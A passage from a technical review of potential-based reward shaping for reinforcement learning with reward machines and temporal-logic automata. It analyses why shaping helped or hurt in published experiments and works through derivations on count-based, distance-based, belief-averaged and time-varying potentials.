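The reward for waiting could explain both. The low-level policy for an edge receives a bonus r⁺, set to 1, for completing it. Without shaping, completing a non-final edge on step n is worth γⁿ⁻¹r⁺ more than waiting forever. If the shaped reward enters the low-level reward as printed, the advantage falls to γⁿ⁻¹(r⁺ − v*(u)) (own derivation):

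| Edges left when the policy starts | v*(u) | Advantage over waiting, r⁺ = 1 | Advantage over waiting, r⁺ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.656 | 0.344 | 2.344 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 2.19 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.1 |

These figures leave out the common factor γⁿ⁻¹. Without shaping, every entry would be 1 in the third column and 3 in the fourth. The final edge loses nothing because its policy ends in a terminal state with potential 0, while every other low-level policy ends in a state with negative potential.

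If this explanation is correct, a larger r⁺ should reduce the harm, and setting the potential to zero wherever a low-level policy stops should remove the distortion. The further experiments in which shaping gave a slight benefit are consistent with this, but Toro Icarte and colleagues do not report which values of r⁺ and of the starting entries worked, and they did not test a zero potential at the end of each edge.

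Moving targets may also explain the harm. The high-level policy estimates the value of each edge while the low-level policies are still changing, so anything that slows low-level learning also leaves the high-level policy with outdated estimates. If this were the main cause, training the low-level policies first and then freezing them would remove most of the harm. Neither the 2019 nor the 2022 experiments included this test.

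### Why it failed in the water world

The simplest explanation for why shaping did not help in 2019 is that there was little room for improvement. Camacho and colleagues describe QRM without shaping as already highly effective in that experiment, and moving balls sometimes run into the agent by chance. But this cannot explain why shaping made results worse in 2022.

The sign of the potential could explain the harm. In one water-world task, the agent must touch red, green and blue balls in that order and fails if it touches any other colour first. Under −v*, an agent at the start gets a shaping reward of 0.81 for touching a wrong ball, 0.081 for waiting and 0 for touching red. Under +v*, the rewards are −0.81, −0.081 and 0 (own arithmetic). If the sign is the cause, +v* should turn the loss into a gain, and the harm under −v* should be greatest in the two tasks with a strict order, since only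 those can end in failure. The multitask curves average over all ten tasks, so they cannot show whether it is. Toro Icarte and colleagues also trained agents on the red, green and blue task alone, but they ran no single-task experiment without a way to fail for comparison.

The block-stacking result supports this explanation, because the potential in that task rises towards the goal. But no version of the network used a falling potential, so the experiment did not test the effect of the sign. Nodari tried both signs, but not on the water world.

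The agent's starting value estimates would produce a similar pattern. An untrained network usually predicts values near 0, so shaping with −v* is roughly equivalent to starting below every true value, which discourages exploration. If this explanation is right, adding 2 to the network's outputs would restore the benefit, and shaping would cause the same harm in the office with tables that start at 0. Müller and Kudenko's Mountain Car result suggests the same explanation, but they did not use an automaton.

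The potential 1 − v* could distinguish between these two explanations. In the coffee task it is 0.1 at the start and 0 with coffee in hand, so it is never negative but still falls as the agent advances. It should be almost harmless if starting values are the cause, but it should still mislead the agent if the direction is the cause, because fetching the coffee earns −0.1 and waiting at the start only −0.01 (own derivation).

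Function approximation may also explain the harm. A shared network has to learn values that jump by the difference in potential whenever the automaton changes state, even though the observation of the balls hardly changes. If each automaton state has its own network, the potential is constant within each network, and a single adjustable term in the output can absorb it. Shaping should then do harm under either sign with a shared network and little harm with separate ones (own inference). The two water-world studies fit this pattern, with no benefit using separate networks in 2019 and a loss using shared ones in 2022. They also differ in maps, measures and algorithms, so the comparison is only suggestive. The water-world agents received the automaton state, so its absence, which hampered block stacking, does not explain these results.

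Finally, a deep Q-network learns from targets partly computed from an older copy of its own weights. In the water world, the program refreshed that copy every 100 training steps. Without shaping, almost every early target is close to 0. With −v*, each step adds a positive reward, and the targets climb towards v*. If the network fitted every target perfectly, the value of waiting one edge from the end would reach 0.9 after 22 refreshes, or 2,200 training steps (own arithmetic). The 2019 training ran for about two million steps, so this drift should matter only early on, unless the small learning rate of 0.00001 prolongs it. Refreshing the copy more often should then reduce the harm, but neither study varied the refresh interval.

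The water world experiments differ from the grid world experiments in their networks, starting values and moving objects. Running the same neural network on the office grid would show whether the network alone is enough to cause the failure, but both studies used only tables there.

### What the benchmarks leave out

Every learning task in these studies has a structure that suits automaton distance. The agent can get the coffee and the mail in either order, or the iron and the wood for a bridge, but both orders have the same number of edges. Since no branch is shorter than another, the shaping cannot attract the agent to an easy first proposition or mask progress on another branch (own inference).

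| Case | Where it occurs |
|---|---|
| Trap states in the automaton | Decorations, strict colour orders, broken prerequisites, burnt cells |
| Environment dead ends | Wildfire, and probably the strict colour orders |
| Branches with different numbers of edges | None of the learning tasks |
| Progress that the agent must undo | None |

The wildfire problem contains environment dead ends because the agent can fight only one fire at a time. If two cells have each burned for two turns, the agent will lose at least one of them unless a fire goes out by itself, even though neither automaton is in its trap state yet. In the water world, a ball of the wrong colour may be too close for the agent to avoid. Neither study reports such situations separately (own inference).

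In the block-stacking task, the arm can undo progress by putting a block back on the table, but a correct solution never requires this. In the office and the Minecraft-like world, the automaton permanently records what the agent has collected, so its distance to acceptance cannot rise before the task is complete or has failed.

In the office, automaton edges differ in length, since the coffee may be much further away than the next target. But all successful routes for a task cross the same number of edges, so the ranking remains usable. The potential also treats all coffee stations alike, so a shaped agent has to learn which one is best from the task's own reward, as an unshaped agent does.

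## Potentials that use the environment or learn from experience

A potential that depends only on the automaton state has the same value at every coffee station and on every step between two edges. To improve on it, a designer needs information that the automaton does not contain. Researchers have tried counts of how often the agent crosses each edge, distances measured in the environment, and estimates of how reliable the agent's sensors are. Each corrects a different error, and some make another error worse.

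### Learning how likely each edge is

DRL², the method of Bagatella and colleagues, first assumes that all edges out of a state are equally likely, then corrects this assumption with counts. It can handle tasks that never end, such as one in which a farming robot must weed two fields in turn forever and never enter a third. The robot receives a reward of 1 each time the automaton is in an accepting state. The discount is γ at those steps and 1 at all others. Under this rule, called eventual discounting, a robot that completes rounds forever has a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 for γ = 0.9, whether a round takes 5 steps or 500 (own arithmetic). This suits LTL, in which "eventually" sets no deadline.

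The method works as follows:

1. Treat the automaton as a Markov reward process, which is an MDP without actions. A matrix K gives the probability of moving from each automaton state to each other state, or of staying put.
2. Describe the uncertainty about each row of K with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to 1. Its parameters act like counts from imaginary earlier experience. Moves that the automaton forbids get 0, and the m moves that it allows get α/m each.
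3. Let the agent act, and add the number of times it makes each move to that move's parameter.
4. Draw matrices K from the updated distribution, compute the state values for each, and average them. The values satisfy V = R + γ ⊙ (KV), so V = (I − γ ⊙ K)⁻¹R. Here R is 1 in accepting states and 0 elsewhere, γ stands for a list of discounts with one entry per state, I is the identity matrix, and ⊙ multiplies each row by that state's discount.
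5. For each move from automaton state b to b', add the shaping reward γ(b')V(b') − V(b) to the task's own reward. Train the agent, then return to step 3.

Bagatella and colleagues set α to 1,000 for tabular agents and to 100,000 for simulated robots, and recomputed the potential every 2,000 steps. The computation in step 4 grows with the cube of the number of automaton states, but is negligible for typical automata, which have fewer than 20 states.

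The formula in step 5 uses the discount of the state the agent enters, while the return uses the discount of the state it leaves. If the formula is applied as written, the potentials do not quite cancel around an accepting state, and each visit carries a penalty of (1 − γ) times the drop in value on the next move. This penalty never exceeds the reward of 1 for the visit, but it could affect which accepting state the agent prefers when the automaton has several (own derivation).

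### Why the values can be flat

Under eventual discounting, value iteration gives every state the same potential if the automaton has no trap state, so the potential gives no credit for progress. An agent that could choose every label would reach acceptance from any state, and the delay would not reduce its return, so every state has the value 1/(1 − γ), or 10 for γ = 0.9. Averaging over random moves gives the same values, because a random walk that can always still reach acceptance will reach it again and again.

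A trap state removes the problem, because the values then reflect the chance of reaching acceptance before the trap. DRL² therefore adds its imaginary failure state to an automaton that has no trap, which has the same effect as discounting every step. When Bagatella and colleagues left the failure state out of the tasks with a row of zones, DRL² did no better than plain Q-learning.

Bagatella and colleagues also tried replacing their transition matrix with others on grid tasks of medium difficulty. One replacement allowed moves between any two automaton states, even without an edge between them. It recovered part of the benefit, but less as the automaton grew. Another came from value iteration and represented a simple version of Toro Icarte and colleagues' method. It did well on some tasks and worse on others, which Bagatella and colleagues attributed to the nearly equal values.

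But this is weak evidence against the usual v*, because the flatness comes from the discounting rule. With an ordinary discount of 0.9 on every step, a task that repeats a round of three edges has values of 2.99, 3.32 and 3.69 as the agent advances (own arithmetic). The tabular learner in these experiments did discount every step, because strict eventual discounting gave it no basis for choosing between most actions. The comparison would have been fairer if v* had been computed with that same discount.

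### What the counts change

The counts reflect risk but not length. Suppose a task has two edges in a row, from u₀ to u₁ and from u₁ to acceptance, and the agent can enter a trap from either state. Acceptance is permanent and has the value 10. Steps outside accepting states have no discount, so the value of u₁ is 10 times the chance of reaching acceptance before the trap. Steps that leave the automaton state unchanged cancel out of that chance.

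With α = 1,000 and three allowed moves in each state (stay, advance and fail), each move starts with about 333 imaginary observations. Suppose the agent then leaves u₀ 1,000 times, 900 times for u₁ and 100 times for the trap. The effect on the potential depends on what happens in u₁ (own example and arithmetic):

| Experience in u₁ | V(u₀) | V(u₁) | Shaping reward for the first edge |
|---|---|---|---|
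| Before any experience | 2.50 | 5.00 | 2.50 |
| 50 successes, 850 falls into the trap | 1.81 | 2.45 | 0.64 |
| Long wandering, no exit | 3.70 | 5.00 | 1.30 |

In the second row, the counts halve the value of u₁, and the first edge loses three quarters of its shaping reward. The agent therefore has less incentive to reach an easy first proposition once it has learned that the next edge usually fails. In the third row, the value of u₁ stays at 5 however long the agent wanders. The reward for the first edge also falls, but only because the agent usually crosses that edge safely, which raises the value of u₀.

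In the two-branch task, where a proposition p is easy to satisfy but leads to an edge that takes 200 steps, the counts therefore never reflect the length of that edge. They also do not remove the masking after p until the agent has completed the shorter route. As completed runs accumulate, the values along the route approach the value of acceptance, so the shaping stops drawing the agent towards p but also stops guiding it (own derivation).

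Experience helps more in the parcel and key example, where the robot has to put the parcel down before it can deliver it. As a share of the value of acceptance, the potential starts at 0.4 while the robot holds the parcel and 0.2 while it does not. After the robot has put the parcel down 1,000 times and picked it up 1,000 times, the potentials are about 0.33 and 0.27. The penalty for letting go falls by two thirds because the counts show that the robot can easily pick the parcel up again (own arithmetic).

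The counts do not solve the problem of the coffee machine behind the one-way door. An agent trapped there stays in the automaton state "coffee held", and its endless steps cancel out like any others.

### Results on grids and simulated robots

Bagatella and colleagues compared DRL² with plain Q-learning and two other methods. One, by Voloshin and colleagues, relabels stored experience with other automaton states, much like the counterfactual experiences of Toro Icarte and colleagues. The other also shapes rewards, using the potential 1/√n(b), where n(b) is the number of visits to automaton state b. This potential favours rarely visited states, whether or not they lie on the way to acceptance.

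In the first set of tasks, the agent started at one end of a corridor one cell wide and had to reach a zone 7, 9 or 11 cells away. Leaving the corridor permanently violated the rule. DRL² learned fastest because it penalized that mistake from its first occurrence, whereas the visit-count potential could do so only after many mistakes. The automaton for this task has a single unfinished state, so the gain comes entirely from the drop in potential at the trap state, not from ranking stages (own inference). DRL² still learned fastest when the corridor was U-shaped and the shortest path to the goal crossed forbidden cells.

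It also explored better on tasks in which the agent had to circle through up to four zones forever without entering the centre. The methods ranked in much the same order when the environment replaced one action in ten with the previous one, and when Sarsa replaced Q-learning. Performance was generally lower with α below 100, because the untrained agent's poor runs then had too much influence on the potential. But Bagatella and colleagues expect a small α to be better if the assumption of equal chances is badly wrong for a task.

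For the robots, Bagatella and colleagues combined DRL² with soft actor-critic, a method that trains neural networks for continuous actions. A robot arm had to stretch out without moving sideways, or line up three cubes. A four-legged robot had to walk down a corridor or visit two zones in order. A cheetah-like robot had to reach four positions in a row, or do front flips forever, with propositions that stood for ranges of its body angle. Results over ten runs per condition were much noisier than on the grids. DRL² matched the stronger alternatives on the easier problems, and Bagatella and colleagues say it is likely to outperform them on the harder ones. Relabelling worked less well than on the grids, possibly because it creates combinations of position and automaton state that cannot occur, and a network may generalise wrongly from them.

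Under eventual discounting, the invariance guarantee also requires that a policy visit accepting states infinitely often. Otherwise, the accumulated discount does not shrink to zero, and the last potential stays in the sum. Bagatella and colleagues point out that this requirement can fail when outcomes are random and the automaton has a trap.

Suppose an agent in a state with potential 5 can make one attempt at the task, which succeeds with probability 0.3 and otherwise ends in the trap. Permanent success is worth 10, so in the original task the attempt is worth 3 and waiting is worth 0. With shaping, the attempt is worth 3 − 5 = −2 and waiting forever is worth 0, so the best policy is never to try. Counts from repeated attempts lower the potential towards 3 but not below it, so the attempt never becomes better than waiting (own example).

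### Distances measured in the environment

Neither edge counts nor transition counts give the agent a direction between two edges. For that, the potential has to depend on the agent's position. Balakrishnan, Jakšić and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Automata-encoded Objectives*, use automata whose edges carry inequalities on the environment's variables, such as "x ≥ 22 and y ≥ 22", instead of propositions. Each edge then corresponds to a region, and a program can measure how far away the region is. Their potential estimates the length of the route that remains:

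Φ(s, u) = distance from s to the next region + distances between the regions after it

If several edges leave u, the potential is the smallest total. It is 0 at acceptance. The distance between two regions is the Hausdorff distance, the greatest distance from any point in either region to the nearest point in the other. Since this potential falls as the agent advances, the shaping reward is Φ(s, u) − Φ(s', u'). It has no discount factor because the method maximises the undiscounted reward over episodes of limited length.

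In one task on a 25-by-25 grid, the agent has to visit region A in the top right corner, then B in the bottom right, then C in the top left. From the bottom left corner, the distance to A is 44, counting horizontal and vertical cells. The distance from A to B adds 22 and from B to C adds 43, for a total of 109. Each step toward A earns a reward of 1, while the automaton distance stays at 3 until the agent reaches A. Stepping into A at its nearest corner lowers the total from 66 to 62 and earns 4 (own arithmetic).

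Balakrishnan and colleagues compared this position-dependent potential with no shaping and with an edge-count potential that Lavaei and colleagues proposed in 2020. They trained the agent five times with each method, and it slipped to a neighbouring direction on one move in ten. On the task with A, B and C, the agent learned nothing useful in 50,000 training rounds with no shaping or with the edge-count potential, but it learned successful policies relatively quickly with the position-dependent potential.

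On a 6-by-6 grid where the agent had to reach one region before a deadline, shaping with the edge count did exactly as well as no shaping. The automaton for a deadline is a chain of countdown states, each one edge from acceptance, so the edge count stays the same until the agent reaches the region.

Another of their experiments tests the two-branch problem. On a 16-by-16 grid with obstacles, the agent could finish by visiting A, B and D, or by visiting C and D. The route through C has fewer edges but takes many more steps. The edge count gives the agent credit for reaching C but not for reaching A, so the agent tended to choose the longer route. The position-dependent potential and no shaping both did far better than the edge count. The edge count also did poorly on a 4-by-4 grid where the agent had to keep visiting two cells within five steps of each other, which Balakrishnan and colleagues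 also blame on misleading local maxima.

They present their potential as preserving the optimal policy, but episodes that run out of time break the condition on terminal states. An episode that ends at a remaining distance D has a shaped return of Φ(start) − D, so the agent is rewarded for finishing near the goal. Suppose that completing the task gives a reward of 10, and leave out Φ(start). A policy that succeeds one time in ten, and otherwise ends 10 cells away, scores 1 − 9 = −8 on average. A policy that stays 2 cells from the goal and never reaches it scores higher, at −2 (own example). Setting the potential to zero when time runs out, as Grześ requires, would remove this preference for the policy that never succeeds.

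The distances also ignore walls. This did no harm in the branching task, because the two routes looked about equally long, but it could make other cases worse. With the one-way door, the potential would lead the agent straight to the near coffee machine, three steps away, whereas automaton distance treats the two machines alike. The robot with the parcel would earn a reward for every step towards the locked door, then lose those rewards as it moved away to fetch the key (own inference). If the designer has a map, shortest-path lengths that respect walls and door directions would correct the error with the one-way door. To correct the error with the locked door, the map would also have to record which doors the robot can open and what it needs to open them.

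Levina and colleagues also use the distance to the target, but not as a potential. They give the agent either a bonus for each step closer or a penalty equal to the distance. In a grid without obstacles, agents learned significantly faster with either method than with an ordinary reward machine, though the designer has to balance these rewards against the final reward.

The same distance d could serve as a potential without that balancing. With Φ = −d and a target 20 cells away, a step closer earns 20 − 0.9 × 19 = 2.9, waiting earns 2 and a step back earns 1.1. The designer can add a constant so that waiting earns no reward early in training. But when the agent reaches one target, d jumps to the distance to the next, so the potential falls sharply and the agent at first learns to avoid the target it reached. Adding the distances between later targets, as Balakrishnan and colleagues do, prevents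 this (own derivation).

### When the agent is unsure of the automaton state

All these methods assume that the agent knows which propositions are true. A robot's sensors are sometimes wrong, and one incorrect reading can put the automaton in the wrong state for the rest of the episode. Parać and colleagues address this by having the agent keep a belief, which assigns a probability to each automaton state. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* extends their method to neural networks.

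The belief starts with the sensors. In the office grid of 108 cells, two cells have coffee, so before any reading the chance of being at one is 2/108. Let the coffee sensor be right 99 per cent of the time, both when there is coffee and when there is none. By Bayes' rule, the chance that there really is coffee when the sensor fires is

0.99 × 2/108 ÷ (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65

The agent is rarely at a coffee cell, so a third of all firings are false alarms. The program then moves probability along the automaton's edges in proportion to the probability that a firing is correct. After one firing, the belief is about 0.35 in u₀ and 0.65 in u₁.

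An example in the 2026 paper applies the averaged potential to an agent that was certainly in u₀ and is now equally likely to be in u₁ or at acceptance. With the linear potential, u₀ and u₁ have potential 3 and acceptance has 4, so the shaping reward is 0.9 × (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 4) − 3 = 0.15. By my calculation, this is midway between the −0.3 for a certain move to u₁ and the 0.6 for certain acceptance. An uncertain detection therefore earns partial credit, and a later correct reading adds the rest.

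Averaging does not improve the underlying distances, and it lets a trap's large distance affect the potential even when the agent is probably not in the trap. If the program uses 10⁶ in place of a trap's infinite distance, a 1-in-10,000 chance of having broken a decoration lowers the potential by about 100, while fetching the coffee raises it by at most 1 (own arithmetic). The potentials still cancel within an episode because the belief is one of the agent's inputs. But the program ends an episode as soon as the belief in the terminal states reaches one half, when the potential is not zero, so the invariance guarantee does not strictly apply (own inference).

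The belief can also grow without new evidence. The update treats every sensor reading as independent, so if the agent stands still on the coffee cell and the sensor keeps firing, the belief in u₁ rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then 0.96. With potentials of 2 and 3 for u₀ and u₁ and a discount of 0.99, the first repeated reading earns a shaping reward of about 0.20, whereas standing still would earn −0.03 if the agent were certain of u₁ (own arithmetic). This overestimation had little practical effect in the paper's experiments.

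False alarms also add up, because this automaton has no edge from u₁ back to u₀. An agent that goes 500 steps without finding coffee gets about five false alarms from the 99 per cent sensor, after which its belief that it has coffee exceeds 0.99. The sensors in the experiments were more accurate. In the noisiest setting, "80 per cent confidence", a detection is correct 80 per cent of the time, which for coffee requires a sensor that is right on about 99.5 per cent of steps (own arithmetic).

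In both papers, the program learns the automaton from noisy experience while it trains the agent. The 2024 version stored values in tables, and its agents performed about as well as agents with handcrafted machines. The 2026 version used PPO. In most tests, noise affected only the sensor for the first required proposition, or both the coffee and mail sensors in the task that needs both. When detections were correct 90 per cent of the time, agents solved all three office tasks. At 80 per cent, they still solved the coffee task and the coffee-and-mail task but did worse on visiting A, B, C and D, mainly because of one difficult set of maps. A method that learned the automaton as if the sensors were perfect did much worse under noise.

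These comparisons test the whole method rather than the potential alone, because shaping was on by default and the researchers switched it off only for the coffee task. In that task, final performance was similar either way, but agents with shaping learned faster and ended with slightly higher returns. The researchers attribute this to shaping rewarding partial completion. In the handcrafted coffee machine, however, u₀ and u₁ have the same potential because of the direct edge to acceptance, so the explanation fits only if the learned machine lacked that edge (own inference). In the 2024 experiments, the benefit of shaping depended on the noise level, while in the 2026 experiments shaping made little difference. They suggest that the later agents depended less on shaping because more experience was collected before the first automaton was learned.

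Agents also learned three tasks in the water world, including touching red, green and blue balls in order, nearly as well as agents with a handcrafted machine. Toro Icarte and colleagues had found that shaping made learning worse in that environment. Their potential fell towards the goal, while this one rises, so the result fits the suspicion that the sign of their potential caused the problem. It cannot confirm that suspicion because there was no run without shaping.

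### When the potential changes during learning

The counts in DRL² change the potential while the agent is still learning, and so does a program that replaces its automaton with a better one. The original invariance theorem assumes a fixed potential. Devlin and Kudenko extended it in 2012 to potentials that change over time, with the shaping reward

F = γΦₜ₊₁(s') − Φₜ(s)

where each potential carries the time at which the agent was in that state. Over an episode of N steps, the sum is γᴺΦ_N(s_N) − Φ₀(s₀). The terms in the middle cancel as before, because the program uses the same number when the agent arrives in a state and when it leaves. The potential may therefore change in any way between steps, even in response to the agent's behaviour, provided that the last one is zero.

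The cancellation fails if an update comes between arrival and departure and the program uses the new value for the departure. Suppose the potential of u₁ is 5 when the agent enters, and an update then lowers it to 2.45. The agent gains 5 on arrival but loses only 2.45 on departure, so it keeps 2.55 before discounting (own arithmetic). A single such update hardly matters, but if the potential drops after every first visit, as in the scheme of Cai and colleagues, the difference becomes a regular bonus that can change the best policy.

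DRL² avoids the problem in another way. It stores the agent's experience without shaping rewards and adds them when it draws a batch for training, so it uses the current potential for the states before and after each step. Each batch therefore matches a task with a fixed potential, but the agent's table still reflects the old potential.

By Wiewiora's equivalence, a shaped learner with table Q behaves like an unshaped one with table Q + Φ. Updating the potential therefore has the same effect as adding, in each automaton state, the change in that state's potential to the agent's current estimates (own derivation).

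In the two-edge example with the long second edge, the update raises the potential of u₀ from 2.5 to 3.7 and leaves u₁ at 5. The agent becomes more optimistic about every cell it can occupy in u₀, and for a while it prefers exploring there to crossing a known edge. Bagatella and colleagues multiplied the shaping reward by 0.1 in their grid experiments, which would reduce this jump from 1.2 to 0.12. They acknowledge that the changing reward can cause problems, especially in very random environments and for agents that learn from stored experience, but they consider the effect usually negligible.

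The discount determines how long the extra optimism lasts. With a discount of 0.99 on every step, it shrinks by about 1 per cent each time the agent updates all its entries. With a discount of exactly 1 outside accepting states, the values of two neighbouring cells can stay inflated indefinitely, because each takes its target from the other and moving between them carries no penalty (own derivation).
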